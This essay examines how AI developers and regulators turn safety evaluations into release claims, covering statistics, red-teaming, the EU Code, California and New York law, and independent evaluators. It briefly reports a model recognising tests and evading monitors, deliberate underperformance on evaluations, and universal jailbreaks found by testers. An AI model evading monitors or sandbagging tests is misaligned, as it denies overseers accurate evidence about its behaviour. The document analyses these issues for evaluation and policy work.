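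Anthropic's decision depends more on the low feasibility scores and on its finding that the model misjudges how novel ideas are and which technical details matter. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that the model was not yet close to the threshold, but weaker grounds for a firm claim that the capability was absent. If each of the 32 participants had submitted a separate report and none was feasible, the chance of a feasible report could still be as high as 9% (the one-sided 95% limit). At least some participants worked in teams, so there were fewer independent results. With 16 teams of two, the limit would be 17%.

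The participants' tools may also have lowered their scores. Teams reported significant operational problems, which the card attributes partly to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. An attacker with better software might get better results from the same model. OpenAI's guidance to outside evaluators calls this kind of avoidable shortfall a measurement failure when the claim is about capability.

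Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 and thinks Anthropic's judgements usually turn out well, but he asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, readers can't check whether the increase in the results was large enough to matter for the decision. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an earlier essay about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, similarly argues that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate that a model is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also placed them below CB-2, with some uncertainty.

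Mowshowitz disagrees with a different decision, that the model had not crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Such an estimate can establish that a model is below a threshold only if the threshold is above the whole range. Otherwise, a precautionary rule would favour treating the threshold as crossed, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 in 2025.

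### Six mistaken inferences

Developers can easily make several mistaken inferences in these decisions. The first five in the table would make a model look safer, or its abilities better established, than the evidence supports, and the last would make it look more dangerous.

| Evidence | Mistaken conclusion | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testers found no failure | The model lacks the capability | Evidence that the test would have found it |
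| High benchmark score | People achieve more with the model | Results from similar people without it |
| Lower attack success rate | Lower risk | How many people attack, how they adapt and what a success gives them |
| High classifier sensitivity | The safeguard stops that share of misuse | Coverage, sensitivity to real attempts and what blocked users do next |
| No significant effect in a trial | The model has no effect | An interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter |
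| One successful attack | High risk | How often it would happen and how much harm it would add |

Anthropic avoided two of these mistakes with Opus 4. The trial result fell short of the level of concern, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model had no important effect or that it lacked the capability. The CB-2 decision comes closer to the first mistake, because a low score did keep the model below a threshold. That decision is still defensible as a judgement about what is likely, but it would be a mistake to cite it later as proof that the model can't help with novel weapons.

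Benchmark scores can mislead in both directions. A high biology score is enough to justify precautions even though it doesn't measure uplift. But the slight fall in GPT-6.2's scores is not evidence that the model gives attackers less help than GPT-6 did. GPT-6.2 might explain things more clearly or need less skilful prompting, which could matter more to a novice than a few points on a knowledge test.

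#### Safer than the last model

Claims that a new model is safer usually rest on failure rates from tests. Based on comparisons with earlier models, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that people designed.

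Many test sets are too small to support even that comparison. Kaur calculates that if a new model cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with a one-sided test. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Running both models on the same prompts and comparing the results item by item can raise that chance, but a small test will often miss a real improvement or decline.

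Risk can also rise when the failure rate really has fallen. If a model fails half as often but receives three times as many dangerous requests, failures rise by half. If the new model is also more capable, each failure may give the user better help. Attackers also change their methods, and *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article about how developers turn test results into public statements, cites a Google DeepMind report to argue that tests with non-adaptive attacks can produce false confidence.

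The same article examines how a single label can hide differences between results. OpenAI gave its 2024 model GPT-4o one medium-risk rating for persuasion, although the findings differed between modalities. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell which modality caused the concern, and a developer needs to know that when deciding which safeguards to add.

#### How often safeguards trigger

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Customers can use this figure to estimate how often the safeguards will interrupt their work. It does not measure how much misuse there is or how much of it the safeguards stop.

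Suppose that safeguards on the invented assistant triggered in 5% of its 10 million daily conversations. That would be 500,000 conversations, compared with 100 real attempts to get dangerous help. If the safeguards went from catching none of these attempts to catching all of them, and nothing else changed, the trigger rate would rise from 5% to 5.001%, and nobody could detect the improvement from the published figure.

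#### Overreacting to one success

UK AISI's experts repeatedly found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's models, and SecureBio found a variant that almost never refused requests on one hazardous task. These results disprove any claim that the tested safeguards always work, but they don't show that releasing the product would cause many attacks.

A single success can be enough to delay a release, even though it does not measure the risk. If a developer has promised that no tester will find a universal jailbreak within a set budget, finding one within that budget breaks the promise. If the problem can be fixed within a week, as SecureBio's was, the developer hardly needs to estimate the risk first.

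Critics can make the related mistake of treating poor reporting as evidence of a dangerous capability. If a system card doesn't explain why its results indicate safety, readers have less reason to believe that the model is safe, but the safety claim can still be true. For example, METR agreed with one of Anthropic's risk ratings despite finding the report's own evidence inadequate.

### What developers say reports should contain

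In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state which of three kinds of claim a test is meant to support, because each kind needs a different setup.

| Claim | Setup | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have | Tools, budget, cost and why the setup is realistic |
| One system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with shared or standard software chosen in advance | The shared setup, costs and known limitations |
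| Safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker | The strongest credible attack by that kind of attacker | Safeguards in place, method of attack and effort allowed |

Matching the test setup to the claim would prevent some of the mistakes above. Under this guidance, a test with simple prompts supports only the claim that safeguards resist simple prompting, not that they withstand experts. OpenAI also wants evaluators to review samples in every assessment for shortcuts, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. It wants them to report how many samples were compromised by refusals and how confirmed problems affected the scores.

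OpenAI wrote the guidance for third parties, so it doesn't commit the company to reporting its own tests in the same way. It also leaves open how evaluators should test for misalignment. The GPT-6.2 results on misalignment are the hardest to interpret, because the model recognises more tests and is sometimes better at evading monitors.

Anthropic's November guidance defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and separates this from tests of specific capabilities. Safety evaluations include requests where the user means no harm but a wrong answer could cause it, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic uses these evaluations to decide whether a model is ready, which safeguards to release with it and what to work on next, but acknowledges that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

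Published reports often lack basic information about harm rates. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the information about related prompts that readers need to interpret the rates.

The number of trials matters because the same percentage can be strong or weak evidence. One failure in 100 trials and 100 failures in 10,000 both give a failure rate of 1%, but the first is consistent with a true rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%, and the second with about 0.8% to 1.2%. These ranges assume independent trials, so a reader also needs to know whether the 10,000 trials used unrelated prompts or repeated 100 prompts 100 times each.

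Kaur proposes a reporting template that developers could mostly fill in from data they already have. They would report the kind of harm, the unit of a trial, both counts, the number of responses per prompt and an upper limit on the failure rate. They would also report how often the method finds the failure in a model known to have it, which would take more work for developers that haven't run a positive control. Finally, they would state the strongest claim the test supports. For example, after 520 clean prompts, a developer worried about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 should report a limit of 1 in 174 instead of saying that it observed no harmful outputs.

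Kaur wants developers to say when a failure is too rare for any feasible benchmark to measure, and to name the other evidence they are relying on. This would suit decisions like the one on CB-2, which depended on expert graders and on judgements about the model's weaknesses.

Kaur also recommends that developers register their decision criteria before they see the results. Anthropic could, for instance, publish the feasibility score at which it would treat CB-2 as reached. If that score were 5 out of 10, readers could see that a best result of 3 was below it and that a later result of 6 would require stricter safeguards. They could also argue about whether 5 was the right threshold before a release depended on it.

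## What regulators and public bodies ask for

No one has to follow Kaur's reporting template or advance criteria unless a law or code requires it. As of the end of 2026, the main rules require large developers to assess catastrophic risks and report their findings, but rarely specify how strong the evidence must be.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. One way to comply is to follow a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that deals with these risks.

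The Code is voluntary, as CSET notes, but the Act is law, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

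| Subject | Words of the Code | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of tests | "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" | The number of trials and the population of uses |
| Size of the risk | "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" | Any figure, since "moderate" is an acceptable answer |
| Thresholds | "defined in terms of model capabilities" | How much harm a capability would add |
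| Safeguards | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | The number of attacks and the acceptable failure rate |

Developers who sign the Code have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the tests they run may support only much weaker claims. The Code lists question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples of suitable methods, but doesn't require any particular one.

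The mismatch between the risks the Code describes and the thresholds it accepts is clearest for biological weapons. The Code describes this risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This risk is counterfactual, since it depends on what those actors could do without the model, but the thresholds need only refer to the model's capabilities. Suppose two models each score 60% on a virology benchmark, one when no other public model scores above 30% and the other when several rivals also score 60%. Both would reach the same threshold, although the first probably lowers the barriers much more.

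Capability thresholds still make sense as a trigger for safeguards. Developers can check them quickly, and they prevent each company in turn from arguing that its own model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

The Code also requires developers to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. This comparison shows how much the safeguards reduce risk, but not how much risk the whole system adds.

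#### Red-teaming and rigour

The Code doesn't treat red-teaming as proof of safety. It requires developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaks at a "breadth and depth appropriate" to how much they rely on them, but it sets no minimum number of campaigns and doesn't require a positive control. A developer could therefore try to present a single campaign that found no jailbreaks as proof of safety, though it would be very weak evidence. The AI Office would have grounds to reject feeble testing, because testers must match the skill of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios.

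The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It gives large samples and adequate statistical power only as examples of how to show internal validity. External validity concerns the assumption that test results carry over to real use, and a developer may show it by documenting the test environment and "the ways in which it diverges from the real-world context". But documenting a difference doesn't establish that the results carry over despite it. For example, reporting how often a model recognised the tests wouldn't show how that affected its failure rate.

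Under the Code, developers can skip independent external testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Suppose the old model's true score on a 500-question benchmark is 60% and the new model's is 63%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the new model has about a one in six chance of scoring no higher than the old one. The Code requires a safety margin to cover such errors but sets no minimum size for the benchmark.

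Other provisions come closer to what Kaur recommends. Developers must define measurable thresholds in advance, describe the safeguards each one would require, and state what would invalidate their justification for release. They must finalise the framework containing the thresholds at least two weeks before release. By then they will probably have most of their test results, so a developer could choose a threshold that its model passes.

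The AI Office receives the developer's full report, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a judge had wrongly scored 10% of the responses in a test, five random examples would include none of those responses 59% of the time. The Office can ask for more examples, but its staff have to read them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to have 100.

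### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their risk thresholds and safeguards, and a transparency report for each new model. The report must include assessments of the model's catastrophic risks conducted under the developer's own framework, give the results, and describe the involvement of any outside evaluators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a system card can serve as the report.

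These assessments cover catastrophic risk, but the developer's framework determines what evidence goes into them. Suppose one framework requires testing with 520 harmful prompts, and another requires several independent red-team campaigns, a positive control and an uplift trial. Both developers would meet the duty to disclose if they followed their frameworks and published the results, even though the first would have much weaker evidence.

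The law therefore comes close to treating disclosure of a test as evidence that the test was adequate. This was deliberate. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill's approach as very light-touch, with "transparency as the means of ensuring safety". A July 2025 draft would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to another Assembly analysis. Even those audits would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, not whether the protocols were any good.

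*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that without robust outside verification the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It cites the warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" from the California expert report that led to the bill. That criticism seems right, but disclosure is still worth having. Kaur could point out that counts were missing from developers' documents only because the developers had published those documents.

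New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by that date. Chip Dispatch reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the team that will enforce the law.

The Act applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a material contribution to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" or to over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. As in California, developers have to publish frameworks and transparency reports. Publishing a capability score would not establish whether a model's contribution is material, because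 that depends partly on what people could have done without the model.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports, like the ones developers publish themselves, can establish that a failure happened in real use, but not how often such failures occur. The reports to the state are exempt from New York's public records law, so outside researchers won't be able to combine them with other data.

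New York defines some incidents more narrowly than the EU Code does. Two of its categories are loss of control of a model and theft of its weights, but each counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. An AI agent that broke into a company's systems without hurting anyone would fit neither category. The EU Code requires a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and an analysis of what caused it.

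New York lawmakers are considering a second RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors. Whether these audits improve the evidence depends on whether auditors could reject an inadequate test or only confirm that the developer ran it.

### The federal position

The US government has a framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, but almost nobody outside the government knows what it contains. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that after Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the documents, the government released 132 pages, nearly all redacted. In September the group was still pursuing the rest in court.

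Outsiders therefore can't tell which claim a developer has to establish, or whether the evidence could establish it. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but they don't apply to the criteria. The government could publish the failure rate it tolerates and the kind of attacker it assumes without revealing the prompts.

None of the bills before Congress had become law by 4 December. Transformer, an AI policy news site, compares three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. To approve a model, a regulator has to decide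 what evidence is enough, so the MONITOR Act would give officials a decision that SB 53 leaves to developers.

### Guidance for evaluators

Public bodies have given more detailed advice in non-binding documents. One is the July 2026 *Best Practice* from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It advises outside evaluators to decide why they are testing a model, define exactly what they want to measure, and explain why the chosen benchmark measures it. It also recommends that they inspect the test items by hand where possible, check whether the best models already score too highly for the benchmark to separate them, and compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

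This is good advice for running a benchmark, but the document covers only automated tests, which largely measure capability. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and human uplift studies. It also leaves out how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and get a sound capability score, but have no guidance on whether that score justifies a release. The network acknowledges a related danger, that automating can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score.

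*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), deals more directly with what a result means. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents. A test that represents a typical user asking a single question, for example, should differ from one that represents someone making hundreds of attempts to get round the safeguards. The guidance also asks evaluators to report the model's version and settings, how far people checked the automatic scoring, and any conflicts of interest.

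ISED wants confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Even if it got the same 83 right, plus four more, two equally good models that differed on four questions would split them that unevenly by chance one time in eight.

The guidance also advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material and part of each test set. They can still describe how they built and validated the data, and share sensitive details with governments or the developer.

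### The comparison with drug approval

Before a confirmatory drug trial begins, its organisers write down the claim they hope to support, the type and number of patients they will recruit, the comparison treatment and the main outcome. If the drug fails on that outcome, they can't simply declare that another one was more important.

A similar claim for an AI model might be that it raises novices' success rate at certain laboratory tasks by less than 5 percentage points over already public models. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the public models and the new one adds nothing. A trial would need about 445 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point gain, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is 890 people, almost six times as many as took part in the Active Site trial.

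The Active Site researchers fixed their main outcome and sample size in advance, so trials of AI can do this. None of the published rules described here requires such a trial. The Code suggests that 20 business days, which is half the length of the Active Site trial, is enough for most evaluations.

The comparison with drug approval is limited because an approved drug stays chemically the same, while a developer may change its model or safeguards within weeks. Drug trials can also measure the outcome that matters in the patients who need the treatment, but researchers cannot ask people to attempt a biological attack. A regulator could still have the claim and the criterion set before the results are known, as in drug approval, without expecting the same certainty.

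### What independent evaluators can add

Outside evaluators can find errors that a developer has missed or has reason to overlook, and they can report on evidence that the company won't publish. How much they can do depends on their access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a model's final version, shortly before release, is too late for some risks, because severe failures can occur while a company is using the model internally. It gives the example of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than such tests are run. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

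In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The announcement also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace.

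*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, gives the fullest account of the terms of METR's access. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

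METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is among the first results of this access. It states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and how uncertain it was, but can't check much of the reasoning.

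Access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of a company report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

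#### What they cannot fix

More access doesn't let evaluators conclude from a clean test that a failure is impossible, or find out how many attackers there are. EconoTimes cites Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that skilled evaluators and repeatable tests are needed as well as access.

The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That could pay for many more tests, but it won't by itself give evaluators the right to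 see what a company wants to hide.

Evaluators can't make anyone act on their findings either. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company that credited the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

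The 86% means that the public usually can't verify a company's response to a finding. Companies did not necessarily ignore that share of the findings, because they may have fixed some problems quietly or announced a fix without saying who had found the problem. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes, modelled on the oversight of drugs, energy, transport and finance.

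*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation groups move the burden of proof away from companies, and that caution should be the default when experts disagree about how likely extinction is and how to make AI safe. This is a fair objection to any rule that allows a release unless an evaluator finds a danger. It applies less to the EU Code, which requires the developer to justify its claim that the risk is acceptable. But the difference will be small in practice if the AI Office accepts weak tests as a justification.

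### Whether fixed standards are premature

Regulators can reasonably defend rules that critics call vague. The Code's preamble calls the choice of the most effective methods an "evolving challenge". Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 followed a state policy blueprint that favoured building evidence and standardising disclosures over prescriptive controls. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

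Suppose, for example, that in 2025 a law had set the danger level at 22.1%, the virologists' average score on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 already scored almost twice that when the test came out, so the law would have treated it the same way as the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers would also have had a legal incentive to keep scores on that one test low, whether or not this made their models safer.

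This is a good argument against writing a particular benchmark into law, but a weaker one against requiring clear claims. A regulator could require every developer to fill in Kaur's template, name the population its test represents and register its release criterion before testing. Developers might choose an easy population or a lenient criterion, so someone with access would still have to review the choices. But the requirement wouldn't need rewriting when a benchmark became too easy. It could have applied to GPT-4o in 2024 and to GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, even though OpenAI needed very different tests for the two models.
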